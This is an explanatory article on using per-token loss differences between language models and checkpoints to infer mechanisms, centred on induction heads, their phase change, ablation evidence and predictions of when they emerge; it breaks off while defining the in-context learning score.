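# Per-token loss differences between language models as fingerprints of specific mechanisms

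## How a loss gap between two models splits into token-level differences

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or digits. A tokenizer, fixed before training, cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can produce. Training uses a very large body of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights at each position to make the token that actually came next more probable. This task is called next-token prediction, and the loss is a number that scores the model's performance on it. Researchers usually compare two models, or two checkpoints (copies of one model's weights from different moments of training), by their average loss on the same text.

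The difference in average loss between two models does not show where the difference comes from. One model may beat another because it copies names better, closes brackets more reliably, or predicts chemistry facts more accurately. Anyone who can run both models can compare their losses on each token and see which tokens account for the difference. Researchers use such comparisons to infer mechanisms, meaning identifiable computations inside a model that produce part of its predictions. The arithmetic is simple, and examining it reveals most of the ways these comparisons can go wrong.

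### Loss, nats and perplexity

A model's loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1, and 6.91 for 0.001. These losses are in nats; base 2 logarithms give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a loss lower by 1 nat means a probability 2.72 times as high.

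*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) treats each language model as a lossless compressor. An ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$, so a model's total loss on a document is the length of the compressed document.

The cross-entropy loss plotted in training curves is the mean of the per-token losses over a text, and perplexity is the exponential of that mean. A mean loss of 2.30 nats gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as a model that always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct. Both measures weight every token equally, and *MesaNet* (2025) warns that this can hide interesting differences, especially between model families with different built-in tendencies.

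### The gap and its slices

Let models A and B read the same text. The token-level gap at position $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \ell_i^A - \ell_i^B = \ln p_B(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \ln p_A(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the token that came next and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. A positive gap means that B predicted the token better. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, use this quantity to compare two models of 7 billion parameters from one family. They point out that a mean gap of 0.04 nats amounts to about 4.1% more probability on the observed tokens, as a geometric mean.

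Now divide the $N$ positions of the text into slices, each a set of positions that a stated rule picks out, so that every position falls into exactly one. Slice $k$ has $n_k$ positions, a fraction $f_k = n_k/N$ of the text, and a mean gap $\bar\Delta_k$. Then

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\Delta_i = \sum_k f_k\,\bar\Delta_k .$$

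The middle step just groups the terms and multiplies and divides by $n_k$. Nothing in it depends on what the models are, so the identity always holds exactly. A slice's share of the gap is its term divided by the total, $f_k\bar\Delta_k/\bar\Delta$. With invented numbers:

| Slice | Fraction of tokens | Mean gap (nats) | Contribution (nats) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens completing a repeated phrase | 10% | +0.50 | +0.050 | 125% |
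| Numerals | 10% | −0.20 | −0.020 | −50% |
| Everything else | 80% | +0.0125 | +0.010 | 25% |
| All tokens | 100% | +0.040 | +0.040 | 100% |

The share for repeated phrases is 125% because Model B's gain on them was larger than its overall gain, which was reduced by a loss increase on numerals. Shares add to 100% only if negative ones are counted as negative. They become unstable when the overall gap is small, since halving the total doubles the share of any slice whose contribution stays the same. If the total is zero, shares are undefined even though the two models may differ a great deal. In that case, contributions in nats are safer to report.

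One way to keep shares between 0 and 100% is to use the absolute value of each token's difference. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which one model reads two versions of a prompt. It measures what proportion of the absolute differences in token-level perplexity falls on a few pivotal tokens. This method is suitable for finding where predictions changed, but not for explaining why B has the lower loss, because a token that B predicts worse would count towards explaining B's advantage.

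When slices overlap, their contributions may not add up to the total loss gap. Li and Merrill label tokens by the piece of source text they cover, and in Python code a single token can consist of a closing parenthesis and a colon. They count that token's gap under both labels. This doesn't distort either label's mean gap, but adding up the labels' contributions would count the token twice. Repeated phrases overlap in the same way, because a token that completes a repeated four-token sequence also completes a repeated three-token sequence. A correct sum requires either giving each token a single label or subtracting the overlap's contribution.

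### What a gap estimates

Some text is unpredictable for any reader. Suppose a true distribution $p$ over next tokens exists at each position, the frequencies with which human writers would continue from exactly there. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, set out the standard decomposition. A model with predictions $q$ has an expected loss of

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}[-\ln q(w)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

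The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) stresses that the entropy depends only on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interpreted the fall of loss with model size as a shrinking divergence on top of a fixed entropy.

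Subtract the expected loss of B from that of A and the entropy drops out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_A) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_B).$$

So the expected gap measures how much closer B is than A to the true distribution. This is worth having, because nobody can read either divergence off ordinary text. Arora and Goyal use a sentence from Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Asked who feared violence, a human reader is certain. A model that splits its probability evenly between councilmen and demonstrators has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, all of it the model's fault. Now take a sentence that reports the result of a fair coin toss. A model that splits evenly between heads and tails also loses 0.69 nats, and no model could do better on average. The loss is the same in both cases, and Arora and Goyal conclude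 that only by asking humans could one tell how much of a given loss is excess. (On synthetic text one can simply compute it. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) generates its training data from a random process over 2,048 tokens with known probabilities, and measures the divergence directly.)

But the cancellation holds only in expectation, and a text has only one token at each position. In the coin example, if model A gives 0.5 to each side and model B gives 0.8 to heads, the gap when the next token is heads is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.5 = +0.47$ nats in B's favor. When it is tails, the gap is −0.92. The average of the two is −0.22, which is exactly B's divergence with its sign reversed, since A's is zero. So B is the worse model but has the lower loss half the time. A list of the tokens on which B gained most will contain many that favored B by chance, and this selection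 effect matters whenever someone uses the top of the list to explain how the models differ. Averaging over many positions reduces the effect of chance. Where the two models agree, chance doesn't affect the gap, however surprising the token. If both gave it 0.001, both lose 6.91 nats and the gap is zero.

A zero gap doesn't show that either model is good, of course. Two models that are equally confused about the councilmen have one too.

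### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose B has learned something A hasn't, and that it matters for one token in a thousand. On those tokens B's loss is 2 nats lower, enough to raise a probability of 0.10 to 0.74. The mean loss falls by $0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$ nats, which lowers a perplexity of 10.00 to 9.98.

Suppose B is also worse on another 1% of tokens, by 0.2 nats each, so that a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.41. This raises its mean loss by $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ nats. In a text of a million tokens, B's total loss is then 2,000 nats lower than A's on a thousand tokens and 2,000 nats higher on ten thousand others, so the two models have exactly the same average loss.

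*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) notes that many behaviours people find interesting, such as the emergence of arithmetic, would be diluted to a "microscopic" change on the loss curve. A change that produces a visible bump must therefore affect very many tokens.

Cancellation also happens in real models. Li and Merrill tracked three 1-billion-parameter models through training, including a transformer and a purely recurrent network, which processes tokens from left to right and carries forward a fixed-size summary. The transformer and the recurrent network had roughly the same loss across all tokens, especially late in training. The recurrent network's loss was about 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, but this was offset by its lower loss on content words that did not continue a repeated phrase.

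Token losses also move in opposite directions between checkpoints of a single model. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training TinyLlama-1B on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked the loss of about 320,000 validation tokens. Loss fell notably on 26% of the tokens, stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. These proportions may not hold for a model trained from scratch, because TinyLlama-1B had already had general training and so started with a low loss on far more tokens.

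Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a longer run in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss of each validation token. A typical token's loss stays on a plateau, drops within a limited stretch of training and then settles on a lower plateau, though the fits also allow for tokens whose loss rises. The fitted steps, summed over all tokens, reproduce the smooth curve of the average loss. A smooth average is therefore poor evidence that the model learned any particular token gradually.

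### Three senses of "rare"

Many claims about loss gaps take the form "B is better on rare tokens", and the word can mean at least three things.

A loss difference on a token can mean that the token is rare. Training adjusts a token's vector mainly when the token appears. *TIDE* (2026) examines WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles in which some tokens occur once and the most common occurs about a million times. It estimates that the vector of a token seen once accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth of the training signal that a very common token's vector does.

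"Rare" can also describe the context, where the next word may be as ordinary as "of" but follows a phrase that rarely appears in the training data. A claim about rare contexts has to state how many words of context it counts, because almost every context is rare if it is long enough. Two-word contexts repeat all the time, but almost any stretch of fifty words is unique.

A skill can also be rare. In Arora and Goyal's model, understanding a text requires a handful of skills from a very large set, and a skill is rare if little text requires it. The same idea underlies the quantization hypothesis, which holds that models acquire knowledge in indivisible pieces called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. Wang and colleagues note that most of the support for such long-tail theories comes from toy models and synthetic data.

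The three can easily differ. In "48 + 76 = 124", the last digits are very common tokens, but predicting them takes addition, which most text never requires. An unusual surname on its second appearance in a news story is a rare word, but a model can predict it by copying, a skill that is constantly useful in text. A slice of infrequent words would group the surname with technical terms that nothing earlier in the document helps predict, and would leave out the sum. Li and Merrill's regressions therefore separate a token's overall frequency from whether it completes a repeated sequence and how far back it last appeared.

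### Conditions for a fair comparison

The identity holds for any two columns of numbers, so whether the comparison is fair depends on how the losses were measured. Both models must be evaluated on the same text, preferably text that was in neither model's training data, since a model that has memorised a passage will predict it well for reasons unrelated to the mechanism in question. Tan and colleagues collect newly published text for this reason. Both models must also have the same preceding context. If one has 8,000 tokens of context and the other only 500, the first will have a lower loss late in a document just because it has more context.

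The third condition is a common tokenizer, and it is the hardest to get around. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for comparing language models by loss, calls a single vocabulary the most rigorous solution where it is possible, because models with larger vocabularies spread their probability over more options and tend to have higher perplexity per token. Where the tokenizers differ, the usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which no tokenizer can change. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

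$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{\text{mean loss in nats}}{\ln 2}.$$

A mean loss of 2.80 nats with four bytes to the token comes to 1.01 bits per byte.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes bits per byte as tokenization-agnostic, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) dispute this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. They consider untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. None of these models has learned anything, so a neutral measure should score them equally. Their bits per byte equal the number of tokens per byte times $\log_2 V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. As $V$ grows, the number of tokens per byte falls and $\log_2 V$ rises, but the two changes don't offset each other. On English web text, the product is lowest near a vocabulary of 24,000. Two existing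 tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, one of which allows tokens to cross word boundaries, differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

Bits per byte is still the compressed length of the text, so a pair of model and tokenizer with fewer bits per byte does predict that text better. Subtracting 0.88 from a comparison of trained models would be wrong, because their predictions are nowhere near uniform. But a pair's better prediction does not establish that its model computes something the other model does not, which is what a token-level comparison is meant to show.

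Comparing losses at single positions is harder when the models use different tokenizers. Tan and colleagues line such models up byte by byte by dividing each token's loss evenly among its bytes, which is a convention. Suppose that model A encodes " Dursley", eight bytes with the space, as one token with a loss of 6 nats, and that model B encodes it as " D" with a loss of 5 and "ursley" with a loss of 1. The totals are equal, but B seems worse by 1.75 nats on each of the first two bytes and better by 0.58 on each of the other six. Patterns at this scale come from the tokenizers, and adding up the loss over whole words or longer spans before comparing removes them.

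Tan and colleagues mostly apply their measure to longer spans, and their results show a last limit, which is that differences in training can look like effects of architecture. On scientific papers, they compared RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model, with Qwen3-8B-Base, which relies on attention. Between 1 and 2 kibibytes into a document (a kibibyte is 1,024 bytes), the recurrent model compressed the text slightly better, by 0.067 percentage points of the original size. Between 16 and 32 kibibytes, it was worse by 0.367 points. One would expect this reversal if recurrent layers gradually lose track of distant text. But the two models come from different developers and differ in training data as well as architecture, and older versions of the recurrent model, trained on shorter documents, fell behind more steeply. So training accounts for some of the pattern. Li and Merrill's pair of 7-billion-parameter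 models shares a tokenizer and is closely matched in data mixture and training recipe, so comparing them gives much better evidence about architecture.

### What would count as a fingerprint

Most proposed mechanisms are parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which uses the list to compute an update and adds that update to it. Each layer has several attention heads, which are the only parts that move information between positions. A head at one position compares that position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. In most transformers, each layer also has a block that then processes every position separately. Heads in different layers can work together because later layers use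 the output of earlier ones. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. It needs a head in an earlier layer to mark each position with the token before it.

A fingerprint, in this setting, is a pattern of token-level gaps that one mechanism would produce and its rivals would not. The second half of the definition does the work. If B is better than A at tokens that complete a repeated phrase, an induction head in B would explain it. So would a cruder habit of favouring any word that has already occurred in the document, and so would B's being a somewhat better model all round. To tell them apart one needs slices on which they disagree:

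| Slice | B copies what followed last time | B favours any word already seen | B is better in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mrs" again followed by "Dursley", as before | better | better | better |
| "Mrs" now followed by "Potter", a name seen elsewhere in the text | worse | better | better |
| A new word after another new word | about the same | worse | better |

The second row, unlike the first, helps us choose between the columns, because only copying predicts that the model will get worse there. Olsson and colleagues found a case of this kind when they used the opening of the first Harry Potter book to compare checkpoints from before and after induction heads form. The later checkpoint was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which came after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". This is a single piece of anecdotal evidence, as they say, but a predicted worsening in the right place is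 harder to explain away than another improvement would have been.

Even a clean pattern of loss differences can only distinguish a mechanism from the alternatives that someone thought to list. Two different circuits that compute the same rule produce the same losses, however the tokens are sliced. Telling them apart requires intervening inside the model, for instance by ablation, which removes a part and measures what changes. The slices are also imprecise. Li and Merrill note that a noun may depend on the state of the story in one sentence and be nearly a copy in the next. They present their results as a description of where the gap concentrates and don't claim to show which layers or heads produce it.

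Finally, a mechanism can leave a clear fingerprint and still explain very little of the loss gap. The pattern of signs is evidence about whether the mechanism is present, but its share of the gap measures how much it explains. In the example of the one token in a thousand, an improvement of 2 nats on that token contributed only 0.002 nats to the gap in mean loss.

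## Before and after induction heads form

Two checkpoints from one training run are easier to compare fairly than two separate models, because they share an architecture and a tokenizer, and the later one has seen everything the earlier one saw. Olsson and colleagues used such pairs to argue that induction heads carry out most in-context learning, by which they mean the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens of a text. They studied 34 transformers, with one training run each, ranging from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. Some of the small models had only attention layers, while the others also had multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. The researchers trained the small models on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 checkpoints of each, enough to track how token losses changed while the heads formed.

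### The two-head circuit

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position and gives more weight to the positions whose keys match better. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again, and that the surname's first token is " D". The circuit then works as follows.

1. At the first " D", a previous-token head in an earlier layer puts its weight on the position just before and copies over what it finds there. The list of numbers at " D" now encodes both the token itself and the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
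2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from "Mrs" and compares it with what each earlier position encodes about its predecessor. The position of " D" matches.
3. The induction head brings over the identity of " D" and raises its logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

If " D" comes next, the same steps at " D" raise the probability of the token that followed it last time, so the circuit can reproduce a long passage one token at a time. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

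A single attention layer cannot do this. In the first layer, the key at " D" depends only on " D", so it cannot match a query for "something that came after Mrs". A one-layer head could attend to the earlier "Mrs", but it would retrieve "Mrs", not the token after it.

More than one circuit can implement the rule, though. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, of a circuit in which the first head finds the earlier "Mrs" and copies its position number, and the second head shifts that number by one and attends to the resulting position. Both circuits would produce the same token losses. The number of heads also varies. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies a two-layer model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads.

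### Scoring heads on random tokens

To find induction heads in many models at many checkpoints, Olsson and colleagues defined them by behaviour. They generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times and measured two things for each head. The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight that the head gives to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a version with a random sequence of $n$ tokens shown twice:

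$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(i,\; i-n+1).$$

Here $\alpha(i,j)$ is the weight the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. The token at position $i$ first occurred at $i-n$, so $i-n+1$ is the position just after it. A score of 1 means the head always puts all its weight on that position.

The copying score measures how much a head's direct contribution to the logits favors the token it attends to. It excludes tokens whose logits rise by less than the average, and is the share of the remaining increase that goes to the attended token. A head counts as an induction head if both its scores are high.

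Random tokens matter because a cruder head could pass the test on ordinary text. In English prose, a head that attends to any earlier word that would fit well in the next position would often land on the right token. In a random sequence, no word fits better than another, so only the order of the earlier tokens helps. The test does not show what a head does on natural text, where the losses are measured.

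### Loss vectors and the turn in training

Olsson and colleagues took 10,000 512-token texts and picked one random position in each, using the same positions for every model. A checkpoint's losses at these positions form its per-token loss vector. Subtracting a later checkpoint's vector from an earlier one's gives the difference in loss at each position.

Each vector is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and a training run is a path through it. To draw the paths, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. They analyzed the 2,400 vectors from all checkpoints of the twelve small models together and plotted every path on the first two directions.

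Early in training, the paths of models with two or more layers turn abruptly, unlike those of one-layer models. If training kept improving the same tokens in the same proportions, the path would be a straight line. Faster improvement would steepen the loss curve without bending the path, so a bend means that the mix of tokens whose losses are changing is different from before. The plot doesn't show which tokens they are, and it leaves out any changes in the other 9,998 directions.

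Three other changes coincide with the turn. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rise from near zero. The in-context learning score rises from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stays there in both large and small models, though later work disputes how to interpret this score. The loss curve also has a bump, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. Everywhere else in training, the curve only flattens. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change, and none of it happens in one-layer models.

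The researchers place the phase change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training in their main text, but at about 1 to 3 billion in their description of the small models. The difference matters for ruling out the training schedule as the cause. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and at about 5 billion the researchers reduced weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. The earlier range overlaps with the rise in learning rate, and the later range ends at about the time of the reduction in weight decay. The better argument against the schedule as the cause is that the one-layer models had the same schedule but no phase change. A second set of small models, trained only on internet books, also went through the phase change.

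The timing is much less certain for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues saved only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each, at intervals that double. For models of up to 16 layers, one checkpoint falls at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion contains a single checkpoint. Two changes that happen between the same two checkpoints will seem simultaneous even if one came well before the other.

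*Embryology of a Language Model* describes tokens by measurements tied to each attention head and flattens these into a map on which similar tokens lie close together. As the induction circuit forms, the tokens that complete repeated patterns separate from the others on the map.

### Gains and losses in a Harry Potter passage

Olsson and colleagues compared each token's loss at the start and end of the phase change on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes were on repeated tokens. For example, " The Dursleys" occurs several times, and the loss on "leys", the last of its four tokens, dropped sharply. The loss on the first " Mrs Potter" went up because the model now predicted the " D" of " Dursley" after " Mrs".

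The increase follows from how copying works. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a head that raises one token's logit takes probability from all the others. If a token had probability $p$ and the head raises its logit by $b$, then the loss on every other token goes up by

$$\ln\!\big(1 + p\,(e^{b}-1)\big),$$

and the loss on the copied token goes down by $b$ minus that amount. With invented numbers, say that " D" had a probability of 0.05 after " Mrs" and the head adds 3 to its logit. Its probability becomes 0.51. If " D" comes next, the loss is 2.33 nats lower than it would have been. If anything else does, the loss is 0.67 nats higher. The head therefore lowers the average loss only if the earlier pair repeats more than about 22% of the time.

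So the mechanism also predicts these rises in loss, which neither general improvement nor a preference for words already seen would explain. A single rise could still be an accident, since every checkpoint does worse than the previous one on some tokens. This case is more convincing because the extra probability went to " D", the token that followed " Mrs" earlier.

A systematic version of this comparison would take every position in a large corpus where a word recurs but a different word follows it, and check whether the losses there rise by about as much as the gains on true repeats imply.

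### Smeared keys

The evidence so far shows that several changes happen together, and Olsson and colleagues point out that they could have a common cause. The phase change might be when a model first learns to make heads in different layers work together. That would produce induction heads but also other two-layer mechanisms, which might account for much of the improvement. One-layer models would miss the change under either explanation.

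To separate the two explanations, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In an ordinary transformer, the key at position $j$ comes from that position alone. In what they call a smeared-key model, each head $h$ uses a mixture of two neighbouring keys:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k^h_{j-1}.$$

The number $\alpha^h$ is learned in training, and the function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)=1$, the head is ordinary. When $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is near 0, the key at " D" is nearly the key of "Mrs", so a head whose query matches "Mrs" attends to " D" directly, without needing a previous-token head.

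With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model. These results count against the common-cause explanation, at least for small models, because a one-layer model has no second layer for its heads to work with. They also count against induction being just one of several large contributors, because we would then expect part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time.

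However, smearing gives every head access to the previous token's key, which heads could use for things other than induction. The experiment also covers only one- and two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms in larger models.

### Removing heads

The most direct test is to ablate one head of a trained model. Olsson and colleagues did this more than 50,000 times, for the heads of their small models at many checkpoints. They ran each text twice, first to record where every head attends, and then with the chosen head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to attend where they had in the first run.

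Removing the previous-token head while attention is fixed leaves its contribution to induction in place, because it contributes by changing where the induction head attends. Removing it can therefore seem nearly harmless even though the circuit depends on it. The researchers also ran the experiment without fixing attention, so that every later computation could change.

They then compared each head's effect with the phase change itself. Let $\ell^{\text{start}}$ and $\ell^{\text{end}}$ be the loss vectors at the start and end of the phase change. The before-and-after vector is their difference, scaled to length 1:

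$$v = \frac{\ell^{\text{end}} - \ell^{\text{start}}}{\lVert \ell^{\text{end}} - \ell^{\text{start}} \rVert}.$$

When head $h$ is removed, a checkpoint's loss vector changes from $\ell$ to $\ell^{-h}$. The head's score is the dot product $v \cdot (\ell^{-h} - \ell)$, which multiplies the two changes token by token and adds up the results. A strongly negative score means that removing the head reverses the phase change's effect on per-token loss.

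In an invented example with three tokens, the phase change lowers the loss on "leys" by 2 nats, raises it on " Potter" by 1 and leaves it unchanged on "of". Removing one head raises the loss on "leys" by 1.5 and lowers it on " Potter" by 0.5. The score is $(-2 \times 1.5 - 1 \times 0.5)/\sqrt{5} = -1.57$. Both "leys" and " Potter" make the score more negative, because removing the head partly reverses the phase change's effect on each.

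In the small models, induction heads had negative scores. This is far better evidence than the Harry Potter passage, since it covers 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and includes tokens that the model got worse at predicting as well as those it got better at. But a head can also score negative because removing it does general damage. In the example, a head whose removal raises all three losses by 0.5 nats scores −0.22. The phase change lowered losses on balance, so any damage to the model tends to partly reverse its effect, and the size of the score grows with the damage. The induction heads' scores should therefore be judged by how far they stand out from those of other heads in the same model.

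Removing induction heads usually resembles reversing the phase change, with exceptions that Olsson and colleagues list as unexplained. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects are much less concentrated in a few heads than in the other models. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops in the second half of training, and removing it also resembles reversing the phase change. So a head can match the before-and-after pattern without being the mechanism that produced it.

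The researchers also measured how removing each head changed the in-context learning score. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning by this measure from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head can disturb an MLP that never meaningfully relied on it. An MLP that normally uses two heads may also still work with only one, which hides the importance of both.

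In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced a head's attention in two-layer attention-only models with an idealised pattern instead of removing it. Attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the loss increase caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches of the current token (and to the first token of the text) avoided about 65% of the increase. Allowing for matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. Even in models this small, about a quarter of what an induction head contributes therefore comes from something other than these literal rules. Causal scrubbing later developed this kind of replacement into a stricter test.

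### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues graded their own case, separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
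| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The word "causal" does not appear in the last column because they removed no heads from their full-scale models. Doing so would have taken too much computation. They estimate that testing every head takes computation proportional to $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, since a larger model has more heads and each test takes more computation. Going from 13 million parameters to 13 billion multiplies the computation by about 10,000.

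Larger models pose another problem because the same heads do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers found two examples among heads that pass the random-token test. When the model reads a French or German translation, one head attends to the English word that comes next in meaning. Another works on lines like "July bird: 0", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Gains from such heads would fall on tokens that repeat nothing word for word, so measuring only literal repeats would understate the heads' share of the gap. A gain on non-repeated tokens would also not count against induction heads, which makes the hypothesis harder to test with token losses alone.

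I expect the weakest step in the argument is the one from "most in-context learning during the phase change" to "most in-context learning at the end of training".

 

Olsson and colleagues are more confident in the claim for the phase change itself than for later training, because a lot could change inside a model after the phase change while its score stays level.

### Predicting when induction heads appear

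Two models with the same amount of training can be on opposite sides of the phase change if its timing varies. Aoyama and colleagues studied what determines that timing. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, and added six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family with early checkpoints. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and used the first upward bend to mark when induction heads emerge.

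Across 35 models, two training settings predicted that moment. One is the batch size $B$, the number of sequences the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The other is the context size $C$, the number of tokens in a sequence. The number of weight updates before induction heads emerge is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Multiplying the number of updates by the $B \times C$ tokens in each gives the number of training tokens, $N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Model size made no detectable difference, which agrees with the similar timing Olsson and colleagues saw across their models.

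Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986, but this somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy because $B \times C$ appears in both counts. In a stricter test, the formula was fitted to 80% of the models and explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the number of updates for the rest.

The formula predicts that induction heads emerge after about 46 million tokens with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and after about 820 million with Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 500 million tokens, a model trained with the smaller batches would have induction heads, but one trained with Pythia's would not. A token-by-token comparison of the two would show a large gap on repeated phrases, which would be easy to mistake for a lasting difference between the models.

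The formula is less accurate outside the range of settings it was fitted to. The small models of Olsson and colleagues processed about a million tokens per update in sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, or roughly 128 sequences at a time. The formula predicts emergence at about 0.37 billion tokens for these settings, well before the 1 to 3 billion they report. They increased the learning rate slowly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may explain some of the delay, since the formula has no term for it.

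Aoyama and colleagues also asked what properties text needs for induction heads to form. They described text by its frequency (the proportion of tokens that have already occurred in the context) and its reliability (how often such a token is followed by the same token as before). They used word-pair statistics from real text to generate artificial text with 60 combinations of the two, and trained a small model on each.

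Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the numbers swapped, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases. A natural explanation is that wrong copies increase the loss. In the second text, a head that always copied would be wrong nine times out of ten, including at every " Mrs Potter".

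In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model on a simple task. Each input listed items with their labels, then repeated one of the items, and the model had to supply its label. They proved that, under idealised conditions such as weights that start at zero, training can change this model in only 19 independent ways. In experiments only three of these mattered. Together they form an induction head, in which each label attends to the item before it, the final item attends to its own label, and the model outputs that label. Training with the other 16 switched off gave almost the same loss curve. In this model the drop in loss identifies the mechanism, because no other mechanism lowers the loss on this task.

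Here the time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, whereas on natural text induction heads emerged after fewer updates when contexts were longer. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another synthetic study. They suggest that a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, the model learns from one prediction per list regardless of length, so a longer list makes the task harder without providing more predictions to learn from.

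## What the in-context learning score measures

Much of the case that induction heads drive in-context learning depends on the in-context learning score, which rises when the heads form and falls when researchers remove them from small models. The score is a simple statistic that more than one change inside a model could move. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that the score mostly tracks the copying of repeated text, and that learning a new task from examples in a prompt depends more on other heads.

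### Two positions in one model

Olsson and colleagues compute the score from the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, averaged over many texts. They subtract in one order in part of their paper and in the opposite order elsewhere. With the sign fixed so that a larger number means more use of context, the score is

$$S = \bar{L}_{50} - \bar{L}_{500}.$$

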